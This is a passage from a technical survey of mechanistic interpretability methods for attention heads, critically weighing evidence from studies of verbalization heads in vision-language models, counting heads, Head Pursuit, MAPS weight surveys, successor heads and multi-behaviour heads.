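*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) defends DLA as a way to find the heads that resolve a conflict between contradictory examples in a prompt. Patching an earlier head that detects the conflict can remove the conflict and so change the answer, even though that head doesn't resolve it. This is a good reason to measure direct effects separately, but path patching can do that too. The argument also doesn't show that later layers preserve the effect of a head with a high DLA score.

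### Testing a decoded head

Suppose a head in layer 20 promotes "Italy" on the Colosseum prompt. A quick first test is to score "Italy" on unrelated texts, as Janiak and colleagues did with "bottom". If the head promotes "Italy" just as much there, its score is weak evidence that it is responding to the Colosseum. If the score depends on the prompt, later components could still cancel the head's effect on the prediction.

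Path patching can then measure the direct path alone by replacing the head's output only where it enters the final sum and recomputing the normalisation. This shows whether the fixed scale distorted the DLA score. It can't detect erasure or backup, because the later components keep their original outputs. The broader version that Wang and colleagues used would include erasure by MLP layers but not by heads.

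If ordinary ablation causes a large drop, the prediction depends on the head, though possibly only because a later head uses its output. A small drop could mean that the head is unimportant, that later components erase its output, or that they make up for its absence.

The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results and used the head's average output over a set of texts instead, which removes only what varies between those texts. If a country name should come next in all of them, the average still contains the head's general push towards country names. Rushing and Nanda advise against zeros because zeros change the normalisation scale the most, and suggest freezing the scale as another option.

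Ahmad and colleagues point out that setting an activation to zero can also add a signal, not just remove one. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. The neutral value is 2, so setting the activation to zero signals "false" more strongly than a real false statement does.

Activation patching avoids some of this by replacing the head's output with a realistic one, such as its output on the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer moves towards "France", the head carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. If the answer doesn't move, the head may still matter. Relation heads, for example, carry almost no information about the subject, but the model does much worse without them. Later components can also compensate for a patched output, as they can for an ablated one.

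Any drop should be compared with a baseline, which random heads from the same layers can provide. If the drop is 0.3 for the decoded head and 0.25 for a typical head in its layer, the decoded head is not unusually important. The layers should match because more components come after an early head and could use or replace its output. Many random heads also write very little on a given prompt, so the baseline should include some whose outputs are about as large as the decoded head's. A clear difference shows that the head is unusually important, but not that it is important for the reason its tokens suggest.

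When ablating a single head has little effect, ablating it together with the later heads that compensate for it can reveal a contribution masked by self-repair. But removing many heads at once damages almost any prediction, so the result should be compared with ablating random groups of the same size.

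## What do head outputs say in models that read images?

Most of the heads described so far belong to text-only models. A vision-language model also takes images, but its language part is an ordinary transformer. The model cuts the image into small square patches, and a separate network, the vision encoder, turns them into vectors. A small connecting network then maps these vectors to the width of the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the connecting network first merges the vectors from each group of four neighbouring patches. The language model treats the resulting vectors as embeddings of extra tokens in the prompt.

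These image vectors don't correspond to words in the vocabulary, so a table of token-to-token effects can't show what a head would write after attending to one. Decoding the head's output still works, because at the last position of a prompt like "What is the animal in this image?", the head adds its output to the residual stream, as in a text-only model, and the unembedding turns that stream into token scores. However, the important heads may differ from those for text. *Same Task, Different Circuits* compared the components that handle the same task on images and on text, and found that the two sets mostly don't overlap, although they do similar work.

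### Heads that read printed words

Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that read words in pictures, or perform optical character recognition (OCR). They scored every head in four models by the probability its decoded output gives to a word printed over a photograph. Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 93% of the words correctly on photographs but only 5% on a plain white background.

The high-scoring heads are mostly in late layers. This could be a side effect of the scoring, since late heads are more likely to write in directions that the unembedding reads. To test whether the models need these heads, Feucht and colleagues replaced their outputs with averages over 1,000 images. Replacing the outputs of the top 10% of heads destroyed all four models' ability to transcribe. Replacing those of an equal number of random late-layer heads did less damage, so being in a late layer doesn't fully explain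 the result.

Ten percent of the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B is a large group, 115 of 1,152. The experiment shows that the group matters, but not that every head in it does. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that reading text from images involves many heads, unlike the sparser retrieval heads that earlier work identified.

The same heads also attend to things other than text, depending on the question. In one picture with the subtitle "[steamboat sound]", the two top-scoring heads of Qwen3-VL-2B attend to the subtitle when the task is transcription, to a mouse when the question is about the animal, and to a lifesaver when the question is about the lifesaver's colour. When Feucht and colleagues forced the top 10% of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model produced the token "feathers". When they forced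 the heads to attend to a branch, it produced "branch". They therefore call these heads verbalization heads.

Some of the heads may have had a similar function before the model learned to process images. Qwen3-VL-2B builds on a text-only model in which other researchers had identified 11 filter heads, which retrieve items from the prompt that match a request. Six of these are among the 45 verbalization heads, compared with about one expected by chance.

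These heads can evidently name an object when an experimenter directs them to it, but the model seems to depend on them much less for general questions than for transcription. In Qwen3-VL-2B, ablating them did not affect performance on questions with yes/no or numerical answers. It affected performance on other questions, such as what type of food a picture shows, only slightly more than ablating random heads did.

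### The verbalization lens

Redirecting attention requires a separate run for every patch. Feucht and colleagues replaced those runs with a single matrix, the sum of the OV matrices of the top 10% of heads. If $\mathcal{O}$ is this set of heads, the verbalization lens is

$$L=\sum_{h\in\mathcal{O}}W_V^{h}W_O^{h},\qquad \mathrm{VerbalLens}(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(xL)\,W_U\big)$$

Multiplying a stream vector $x$ by $L$ gives the sum of what these heads would write if each gave $x$ its full attention. The vector can come from any layer, even though most of the heads are in late layers and would never receive an early vector in an ordinary run. (The formula also omits the normalisation before each head's layer. Its scale makes no difference, because the final normalisation rescales the result, but its learned weights could.)

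Feucht and colleagues chose the lens's heads by decoding their outputs on 1,024 images, but the matrix $L$ is built from the model's parameters and contains no attention weights or anything else from those runs. Chughtai and colleagues similarly passed the Colosseum's stream vector through OV matrices, but they used one head at a time, while the lens combines many. When the lens gives "cloud" for a patch of sky, it means these heads would together promote "cloud" if they attended to that patch, but it doesn't show that any of them did.

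In Qwen3-VL-8B, the lens gives "cloud" for clouds and "pathway" for a sign with that word on it, even at layer 0, where the plain logit lens produces mostly noise. Feucht and colleagues conclude that image vectors already encode words linearly when they enter the language model. This seems right in that a single matrix can extract the words. But the matrix comes from heads trained for a similar purpose, so it does some of the translation from image to word itself.

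They also tested whether the lens can detect objects in photographs from COCO, a standard collection with labelled objects. For each object, they took the highest probability the lens gave its name at any patch. This score separated photographs with the object from those without it almost perfectly at every layer. Using the OV matrices of all heads instead of the top 10% could also rank the photographs well, but the differences in probability were much smaller. Verbalization heads may therefore mainly make the words show up clearly, using information that the full set of heads can also extract.

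Locating an object is harder than detecting it. Feucht and colleagues marked every patch where the object's probability exceeded a threshold, then calculated the intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of marked patches that contain the object, divided by the number of patches that are marked, contain the object, or both. They also measured average precision, which covers all thresholds.

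| Model and measure | Verbalization lens | Plain logit lens | OV matrices of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mean IoU | 0.190 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mean average precision | 0.407 | 0.374 | 0.302 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mean IoU | 0.249 | 0.223 | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mean average precision | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.224 |

The IoU scores for the larger model are close to what a trivial method would achieve. Only 15.7% of the patches contain the object, so marking every patch would give a mean IoU of roughly 0.157, compared with 0.190 for the verbalization lens. Average precision gives stronger evidence that the lens finds the right places, because a random ordering of patches would score only around 0.16. However, the plain logit lens also does well by this measure, and ties with the verbalization lens on the smaller model. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are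 low and suggest that the model may store general information about an image at arbitrary patches, so the right word could appear at a patch that doesn't contain the object.

### Editing image vectors

The lens can also run backwards, from a word to a direction in the residual stream. For a concept such as "tractor", Feucht and colleagues calculated the vector that the lens would turn into the unembedding vector of "tractor":

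$$v_{\text{tractor}}=u_{\text{tractor}}\,L^{+}$$

Here $L^{+}$ is an approximate inverse that ignores the directions $L$ barely responds to, because an exact inverse would amplify them enormously. They then edited the stream at every image position and in every layer:

$$x'=x-\lambda\,v_{\text{tractor}}+\alpha\lambda\,v_{\text{revolver}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{x\cdot v_{\text{tractor}}}{\|v_{\text{tractor}}\|^{2}}$$

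The number $\lambda$ measures how strongly the patch's vector points in the "tractor" direction, so a patch with no trace of a tractor should hardly change. The factor $\alpha$ sets how strongly the edit adds the new concept.

With $\alpha=4$, Qwen3-VL-8B described a photograph of a tractor as a surreal picture of a revolver that someone had modified to look like a classic car. The edit had left the wheels, licence plate and driver in place, and the model included them in its description. In another example, Qwen3-VL-2B described an ant as an iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish, resting on a plant stem.

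A separate language model scored the edited captions for 256 images, and these edits scored higher than edits that used the unembedding vectors directly. This is good evidence that the directions that verbalization heads read affect how the model describes an image. It is weaker evidence about the heads themselves, because other components can read the edited vectors too. Repeating the edits with the verbalization heads ablated would show how much of the effect depends on them. The edits worked best with $\alpha$ above 1, so the new concept usually had to be stronger than the one it replaced.

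### Four types of counting head

Che and colleagues used decoded tokens to assign more specific functions to heads. They first located the count in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using pairs of pictures with different numbers of black dots but otherwise matching layouts. Before layer 15, replacing the image vectors with those from the other picture often changed the answer to the other count. From layer 15 onwards, this effect dropped sharply, while replacing the vector at the last prompt position became more effective, peaking at layer 23. The count therefore seems to move from the image to the text in layers 15 to 22.

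With the logit lens at the last position, the correct number enters the top ten between layers 19 and 26 and ranks first in the last two layers. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* also reports that numbers emerge gradually, with small counts represented in lower layers.

Che and colleagues then sorted heads by their effect under patching, the share of their attention that goes to the image, and the tokens that HeadLens decodes from their outputs. They describe four types:

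- Visual grounding heads, mostly in layer 1, attend to objects and decode to colours and shapes.
- Cross-modal routing heads, mainly in layers 18 to 24, attend to the image and turn what they find into numbers. L19H23 gives 53.5% of its attention to the image, and in one example its top token is the Chinese character for "three".
- Counting aggregation heads, in late layers, collect numbers that earlier heads have written. L26H26 gives only 3.4% of its attention to the image, but its top token is the correct count in 55% of cases.
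- Awareness heads are two late heads whose tokens seem to describe the task. L26H8 decodes to "1" whenever an object is present, and L23H19 seems to indicate how difficult the count is.

The evidence is strongest for L26H26, because patching its output affects the answer more than patching any other head's. Two kinds of evidence therefore suggest that it helps deliver the count.

The boundary between routing and aggregation is less clear. Che and colleagues define routing heads in the main text as having number words among their top tokens, but the appendix describes these heads as not directly encoding numbers. The appendix's thresholds also overlap, since a routing head gives more than half its attention to the image and an aggregation head's top token is correct more than 10% of the time. L19H23 meets both, with 53.5% of its attention on the image and a correct top token 14% of the time.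 The 10% threshold is also easy to meet, because a head that always decoded to the same number could score about 10%.

None of the 20 heads with the largest patching effects is in layer 1, where most visual grounding heads are. Patching between pictures of black dots is unlikely to reveal a head that carries colour, because the colour never changes. Such heads may still help with counting, but we can't tell from their decoded tokens.

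L26H8 isn't among those 20 heads either, so its description as an existence detector depends mostly on its tokens. Every picture in the dot and polygon datasets shows between one and ten objects, so a head that always decodes to "1" looks the same as a head that detects whether anything is there. HeadLens also adds a constant to every head's output, which could produce the same token each time. Testing a blank picture would help distinguish these possibilities.

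The interpretation that L23H19 responds to difficulty has a similar weakness. When a picture has only one dot, the head's top ten tokens include "no" and "unnecessary", which Che and colleagues take to mean that the count is trivially easy. For larger counts, the top ten include digits and Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible". But pictures with more dots are also harder to count, so the head could be responding to the number of dots instead. Comparing easy and hard pictures with the same number of objects would separate the two explanations.

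The accuracy of L23H19 is also uncertain. Che and colleagues write in the main text that its top token is correct 32.9% of the time and call it one of the best aggregation heads, but their appendix table lists 17%, which puts it eighth among the 20 most important heads. The two figures could come from different pictures. The example in the main text uses dots, whereas some of the paper's other HeadLens results use coloured polygons, which are harder for the model to count. But the table doesn't identify the pictures behind its decoding figures. Another possibility is that the main text gives the head's top-ten accuracy as its top-one accuracy. The table lists the correct count as being in the head's top ten in 0.32 of cases, which is close to 32.9%, although 32.9% would normally round to 0.33.

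Che and colleagues used their findings to raise the model's counting accuracy on realistic generated images from 73.5% to 84.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on simple pictures alone reached 79.8%, over half of the gain. The rest came from training selected layers to attend to objects and from sharpening the attention of routing and aggregation heads. The layer training used attention averaged over all heads in a layer, and the sharpening depended on each head's patching effect. The improvement is therefore some evidence that they found useful layers and heads, but little evidence that the names drawn from decoded tokens are right.

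### Describing a head over many inputs

A name based on a few pictures may not describe what a head does elsewhere. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, in *Head Pursuit* (2025), look for a small set of tokens that together account for a head's outputs over a whole dataset. If $a_i$ is the head's output on input $i$, they want a set of tokens $S$ such that

$$a_i\approx\sum_{w\in S}c_{i,w}\,u_w\quad\text{for every input } i$$

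The tokens are the same for all inputs, but the coefficients $c_{i,w}$ can differ. An established algorithm from signal processing, Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, finds the tokens one at a time:

1. For every token in the vocabulary, take the dot product of its unembedding vector with each head output. Add up the absolute values over all inputs and select the token with the largest total.
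2. Find the coefficients that best reconstruct the head outputs from all the tokens selected so far.
3. Subtract this reconstruction from the head outputs and repeat the search on what remains.

A made-up example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "American", (0.9, 0.2) for "Americans" and (0, 1) for "British". A head writes (3, 0) on three prompts and (0, 2) on a fourth. The totals are 9 for "American", 8.5 for "Americans" and 2 for "British", so the algorithm selects "American" first. Subtracting its contribution leaves nothing on the first three prompts and (0, 2) on the fourth. The totals become 0, 0.4 and 2, so the algorithm selects "British" second. Ranking tokens by their original totals would put "Americans" second, even though it adds almost nothing to the description.

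Basile and colleagues compared the algorithm with the logit lens on questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. For the logit lens, they decoded each input separately and kept the tokens that appeared most often among the top five. These are the results for three heads of Mistral-7B, a text-only model:

| Head | Head Pursuit | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| L18H27 | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
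| L24H20 | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| L25H14 | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |

Two different tokens can both appear as "American", for example because one has a leading space. The lists from Head Pursuit suggest clearer topics, such as nationalities and months. They contain fewer near-duplicates partly because subtracting one token also removes most of what similar tokens could explain, so a tidier list is not necessarily more accurate. Basile and colleagues also averaged each head's output over all tokens of the question, so the lists describe the heads' outputs across the whole question, not just at the position where the model answers.

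They describe the logit lens as a single step of this procedure on a single input. Besides the final normalisation, one important difference is that the logit lens ranks signed scores, while the algorithm ranks absolute values. A head that always lowers the logits of months would therefore get the same list of tokens as one that raises them by the same amount. The signs of the coefficients would distinguish the two.

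To find heads for a chosen topic, Basile and colleagues run the algorithm with only the tokens for that topic, such as the names of colours. They rank the heads by how much of the variation in each head's output those tokens can reconstruct. The ranking depends heavily on the word list. In Gemma3-12B, they had to restrict the sentiment list to words that are single tokens, because the method could otherwise select heads that specialise in producing individual letters.

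### Changing the selected heads

This ranking measures a share of a head's output, so a head can rank highly even if it writes very little. Basile and colleagues tested the selected heads by reversing the sign of their outputs or multiplying them by five. For comparison, they did the same with heads chosen by the logit lens and with ten sets of random heads from the same layers.

On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model based on Mistral-7B, they counted colour, sentiment and quantity words in captions for photographs. These are the counts relative to the model's normal captions after changing 16 heads:

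| Words | Reversed, Head Pursuit | Reversed, logit lens | Reversed, random | Times five, Head Pursuit | Times five, logit lens | Times five, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.18 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Sentiments | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.32 | 4.97 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| Quantity | 0.10 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Reversing the selected heads removed most of the target words, while the captions kept at least 83% of their usual score for similarity to human-written captions. For example, reversing the colour heads changed "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" to "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Multiplying the quantity heads by five turned a caption about two women walking dogs into "Three people walking two dogs on leashes", so a caption can gain number words without the numbers being correct.

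These results are much stronger evidence than the token lists alone. But reversing a head's output is more drastic than removing it, so the size of the effect overstates how much the model normally relies on these heads, as it did with the reversed memory head in Pythia-1.4B.

It is also unclear where in the prompt the heads have their effect. Basile and colleagues selected the heads by their average output at the image patches, but changed their outputs at every position, including those where the model writes the caption. They suggest changing heads only at certain positions as future work.

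In image classification tests, reversing 16 heads chosen for handwritten digits reduced LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on those digits to 28% of normal and on another set of digit images to 43%, while accuracy on two sets of satellite images stayed at 90% of normal or more. Reversing the same heads also reduced accuracy on traffic signs to 53% of normal, which Basile and colleagues attribute to the numbers on the signs. This explanation is probably incomplete, because reversing heads chosen for satellite images also reduced traffic-sign accuracy, to 61% or 67%. Traffic-sign recognition may be easier to disrupt in general.

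The logit lens can also find heads that matter, but these heads tend to be less specific. In Mistral-7B, reversing as few as eight heads that Head Pursuit selected for country names reduced performance more on questions whose answer is a country than on other questions. Reversing heads chosen by the logit lens reduced performance on both kinds of question about equally.

Reversing larger groups of heads gave less useful results in some other models. In Gemma3-12B, reversing 32 colour heads left the number of colour words almost unchanged, at 1.06 times the normal level. Reversing 32 random heads reduced it to 0.27, but only because caption quality dropped sharply, to a score of 0.25. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reversing eight colour heads reduced colour words to 0.14 with little loss of quality, but reversing 32 reduced them only to 0.44, close to the 0.51 for random heads.

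## How often can a head's output be read as tokens?

Researchers chose many of the heads described so far because their tokens made sense, so these heads may not be typical. A rate would help, but different studies count different things. Suppose a model has 100 heads and a researcher reports four figures:

- **Share of heads:** 50 of the 100 heads give a recognisable list of words on some kind of text.
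- **Share of important heads:** on prompts about landmarks, ten heads affect the answer, and four of these decode to the right country.
- **Share of inputs:** one of the four ranks the right country first on 70% of the prompts.
- **Share of behaviour:** promoting countries accounts for 30% of what this head contributes to predictions on ordinary text.

One could therefore call heads 50%, 40%, 70% or 30% readable without any disagreement about the facts. (The 68.2% extraction rate for GPT-2 is something else again, because it concerns whole attention layers.)

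Each figure also depends on the test for "readable" and on how an uninformative head would score. Finding a common theme among ten tokens is a weak test, since people are good at finding themes. Requiring the right answer to rank first is much stricter, but any head that writes something useful other than the answer will fail.

### The heads that matter for counting

Che and colleagues give figures based on actual head outputs. They consider a head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B important if patching it changed the logit difference for the answer by more than 0.05, and 43 heads meet this threshold. An appendix table lists how often HeadLens ranks the correct count first for each of the 20 most important heads.

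A head that always decodes to the same number would be right about 10% of the time. Nine of the 20 heads do better than that:

| Layers | Important heads | Right on more than 10% of pictures | Best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 18 | 4 | 0 | L18H10, 3% |
| 19 and 20 | 7 | 3 | L20H5, 22% |
| 22 and 23 | 5 | 2 | L22H13, 48% |
| 25 and 26 | 4 | 4 | L26H25, 77% |

L18H10 and L16H1 are the fourth and fifth most important heads in the model, but L18H10 almost never decodes to the right number and L16H1 never does. Both give at least 90% of their attention to the image. Of the nine heads that give the image more than half of their attention, only two pass the 10% test, compared with seven of the other eleven. The heads that collect information from the image may therefore write it in a form that HeadLens can't turn into digits, leaving later heads to produce the number. They may also carry something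 other than the count, such as where the objects are.

The result depends on the cut-off. Only three heads, all in layer 26, are right on more than half of the pictures. Some of the other passes are doubtful. If L19H23's 14% comes from 100 pictures, as the patching results do, it is little more than one standard error above 10%. Checking for the count anywhere in the top ten is even more lenient, because a head that listed all ten numbers on every picture would score 100%.

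The test also compares a head's output with the true count rather than the model's answer, so a head is marked wrong when it accurately carries a mistaken answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts dots correctly only 76% of the time, and polygons 54%. If the table is based on dots, L26H25's 77% is about the most one could expect from a head that always carries the model's answer.

Extending the nine out of 20 to all 43 important heads is risky. Even if the table's 20 heads are all among the 43, the overall share could be anywhere from 21% to 74%, depending on the other 23. The two sets of figures may also measure importance differently. The 20th head in the table scores 0.054, so 23 more heads would have to score between 0.050 and 0.054 to bring the total to 43. The main text attributes the scores to patching, while the table's caption attributes them to ablation, which might explain the discrepancy.

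The rate also applies only to counting. Che and colleagues ranked the heads again for other visual tasks by replacing each head's output with its average. The 20 most important heads for counting share at least ten heads with the top 20 for reasoning-heavy tasks, an overlap of more than 33% (shared heads divided by all distinct heads in the two sets). On those other tasks, the same heads may well output something other than numbers, and a test for numbers would then classify them as unreadable.

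### Late numbers and early colours

Including the unimportant heads lowers the figures a lot. Averaged over all the heads in a layer, the correct count is in the top ten at most 11% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.6% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older vision-language model. The two models are not quite comparable, because LLaVA counts dots correctly only 24% of the time, so its heads have fewer correct answers to output.

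Che and colleagues report that numbers are absent from the decoded tokens in the first 70% of both models' layers, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B until layer 22. This conflicts with their table, in which four heads in layer 20 have the correct count in their top ten 34%, 29%, 21% and 14% of the time. These heads alone would give the layer an average of 3.5%, even if the other 24 never produced the right number. The two results may come from different pictures, or from translators trained on different data.

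HeadLens also finds colour and shape words in layer 1, long before any numbers appear. Early heads could write what the objects look like, and later heads how many there are. If so, the absence of numbers in the early layers doesn't make those layers unreadable.

But the test for colours and shapes is much easier to pass. A number counts only if it is correct, whereas any colour or shape word counts, even if nothing in the picture fits it. A head that always listed "red" and "triangle" would do well. Such words make up 13.4% of the average head's top ten and 77.2% of the highest-scoring head's, so the best heads do stand out, but this doesn't show that they respond to the objects' colours. A better test would be to change a red polygon to a blue one and check whether the decoded words change too. This would also rule out that the words come from the constant HeadLens adds to every head in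 a layer.

### Surveys of whole models

Testing every head on every kind of text is impractical, so some surveys examine the heads' weights instead. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) does this with a method called MAPS, which uses the heads' OV tables. For most models, these tables start from the first MLP layer's output, as in the study of L10H7.

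For a relation such as country to capital, they collect token pairs like ("France", "Paris") and calculate the share of pairs for which the head ranks the second token highly when given the first:

$$\phi_R=\frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbb{1}\big[t\in\mathrm{top}_k(s)\big]$$

Here $D_R$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathrm{top}_k(s)$ contains the $k$ tokens with the highest scores in the row for $s$. For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 for Llama models because of their larger vocabulary. A head counts as implementing the relation if its score is at least 15%. To test for suppression in the same way, reverse the signs in the table.

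With 20 relations, this identifies 250 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, or 21%. To estimate how many heads would pass by chance, Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads' matrices with random ones that had the same average and spread. Only five of the random matrices passed in GPT-2 XL, and none in the other five models they tested. The 21% is far above chance, but it depends on the list of relations, because a head that does something outside the list counts as unidentified, however clear its tokens are.

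The share can also differ greatly between models. In GPT-2 XL, 60 heads pass the test for capitals, or 5% of the total. In Llama 3.1 70B, only 26 of 5,120 do, or 0.5%, even though the test there accepts the top 25 tokens instead of the top ten. Heads in the larger model aren't necessarily harder to read, since a model with four times as many heads may not need four times as many for capitals.

Elhelo and Geva also surveyed all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B without a fixed list of relations. For each head, they selected the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix lengthens by the largest factor, and listed the five tokens the head promotes most for each. They then asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern or answer "Unclear". GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of heads. The rate was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, and 20% to 60% in the earliest and last layers. L16H11 of Pythia-6.9B,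 for example, maps periods of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year".

The 62% is probably too high. Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads, and in 80% of cases they agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. Applying these error rates to all the heads lowers the share with a visible pattern to about 47%. That figure still includes patterns the students labelled "unnatural" because they served no recognisable function. Elhelo and Geva used random matrices as a baseline only for the fixed relations, so it is unclear how often GPT-4o would find a pattern in a random head.

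### Do the weights predict the outputs?

Elhelo and Geva checked the relation scores, though not GPT-4o's descriptions, against the heads' outputs when the model runs. They used prompts such as "This is a document about England", decoded every head's output at the last position with the unembedding, and counted how often the related token, here "London", was in the top $k$. They then compared this score with the weight-based score across all heads.

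In Llama 3.1 8B, the two scores have a correlation of 0.85 for capitals. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation is 0.67 when the head can attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when it attends normally. In Pythia-12B, normal attention lowers the correlation for copying names from 0.86 to 0.57. The weights predict fairly well what a head writes once it attends to a given word, but less well what it writes in an ordinary run. Most heads score low on both measures, so a high correlation mainly means that the same few heads score high on both.

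The prompt can change how often a head's output is readable as tokens. Judging by its weights, L8H11 in GPT-2 Small should copy 88% of the names in the test. On "This is a document about" followed by a name, the name was the top token only 23% of the time. When the prompt first gave examples of repeated names ("John->John; Donna->Donna"), the rate rose to 92%. L8H11 would therefore count as readable in a survey of weights but mostly unreadable in a survey of outputs that used only the first prompt.

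Elhelo and Geva also removed the heads with the highest relation scores. In Pythia-12B, removing 75 heads for capitals reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while accuracy on two other tasks stayed at about 90%. Removing 75 random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 133 heads for countries' languages reduced accuracy only from 96% to 90%, so the model must have other ways to produce these answers. The random heads weren't matched by layer, so they are a weaker control than they could be, but the unaffected tasks are good evidence that the heads for capitals are specific to that relation.

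Studies of a single task may miss many readable heads. In GPT-2 Small, MAPS identified all five of the name movers and negative name movers known from the sentences about Mary and John, plus 21 more heads that copy names. Only six of those 21 were known backup heads. When Elhelo and Geva restricted attention to the name, the other 15 copied names about as well as expected from their weights.

### Successor heads

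Even when a head's output decodes into clear tokens, much of what the head does may not show up in those tokens. The heads studied in *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) are a good example. When a successor head attends to "Monday", its output promotes "Tuesday", and the same head turns "January" into "February" and "first" into "second". Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

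Like Elhelo and Geva, they searched the weights. A head passes on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than any other day. It is a successor head if it passes on more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, which include numbers, days, months and letters. A random head would be right about one time in seven for days and one in 200 for the numbers up to 200, so chance is unlikely to produce a successor head.

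The test is also more lenient because it compares "Tuesday" only with other days, so hundreds of unrelated tokens could rank above it in the full vocabulary. Numbers up to 200 make up about two-thirds of the basic token list, so a head that only incremented numbers could pass, while one that handled everything except numbers would fail.

One head can handle many kinds of sequence because the vectors for "February", "second" and "2" share a component for their position in the sequence. Gould and colleagues isolated ten such components in Pythia-1.4B, one for each final digit. Subtracting the component for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made L12H0 favour "eighth", the successor of "seventh". Among edits that raised the digit, 89% worked for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, but the method failed for days and letters. Decoding the head's output into a list of tokens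 headed by "eighth" shows the result of this calculation, but not that the head uses the same components for months.

They then measured what L12H0 does on ordinary text, using 128 passages of 512 tokens from Pythia's training data. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average. Where this made the model's prediction worse, they classified what the head had been doing. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total reduction in loss in these cases. Another 33% came from three other behaviours: completing acronyms, predicting a later item in a sequence other than the next, and copying. In one acronym example, the head helps the model predict "AP" after "access points (". The remaining 28.7% fit none of these categories.

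A name based on L12H0's clearest tokens would therefore describe less than 40% of the head's direct benefit to the model. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of L10H7's effect in GPT-2 Small, but that study measured changes in the whole output distribution, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. L12H0's behaviour was also classified by the tokens it attends to and the correct next word, not by its decoded output. If the head attends to "14" and the next word is "15", the case counts as succession regardless of the head's output.

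### Heads with several behaviours

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that Anthropic researchers built to study heads over a wide range of text. The tool describes a head's inputs and outputs in terms of features, which are learned directions in the model's internal vectors. Each feature responds to a recognisable kind of content, but need not correspond to a single token.

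An early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 has three unrelated behaviours. It attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", between the parts of a long word, and from one line break to an earlier one. Its output vectors for the three behaviours form separate clusters. Because a head's output has many dimensions, it can write each kind of information in a different direction, and later components can process them separately, whereas a single MLP neuron always writes along the same direction.

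For a head like this, a list of its most common tokens over many texts would mix the three behaviours and might look meaningless, even if each is clear on its own. A study that tested the head only on years would find one clear behaviour and miss the other two. Such mixing may be less common in larger models. In the MAPS survey, 38% of the identified heads in GPT-2 XL had relations from more than one broad category, such as knowledge and grammar, compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B.

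A head can also have a single behaviour that is too general to state in words. One middle-layer head in Haiku 3.5 copies the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, but also helps with classifying sentiment and with dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues think it always copies whatever the model has marked as relevant, but they aren't certain because they lack a description precise enough to test on new examples. The decoded tokens would be an answer letter in one text and something quite different in another.

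### Information that isn't about the next word

The early head that attends between line breaks helps calculate how many characters are on the current line. This count is useful for deciding when to start a new line, but the vocabulary has no token for "41 characters so far". Elhelo and Geva acknowledge the same limitation in MAPS, which can only represent relations between pairs of tokens and therefore misses idioms and most information about position.

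Other heads write features about recognisable things, but later heads use those features as input. Luger and colleagues traced one case in a text about a trip to Zambia. A head in the middle layers attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". They traced this to an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and writes features related to Zambia at "a". The later head responds to places that don't match, in this case Ivory Coast and Zambia. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

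The earlier head's output might well decode to "Zambia". But the word after "a" is "real", so scoring the head by its effect on the next word wouldn't reveal its purpose.

The weights suggest that many heads write for others in this way. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compare the directions one head can write in with those that a later head's queries, keys or values read. Their measure is

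$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions each head uses and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets of directions. In GPT-2 Small, $m$ is 64, so the measure is 64 for a perfect match. Two random sets would score about 5.3, since the stream has 768 dimensions and 64 × 64 / 768 ≈ 5.3.

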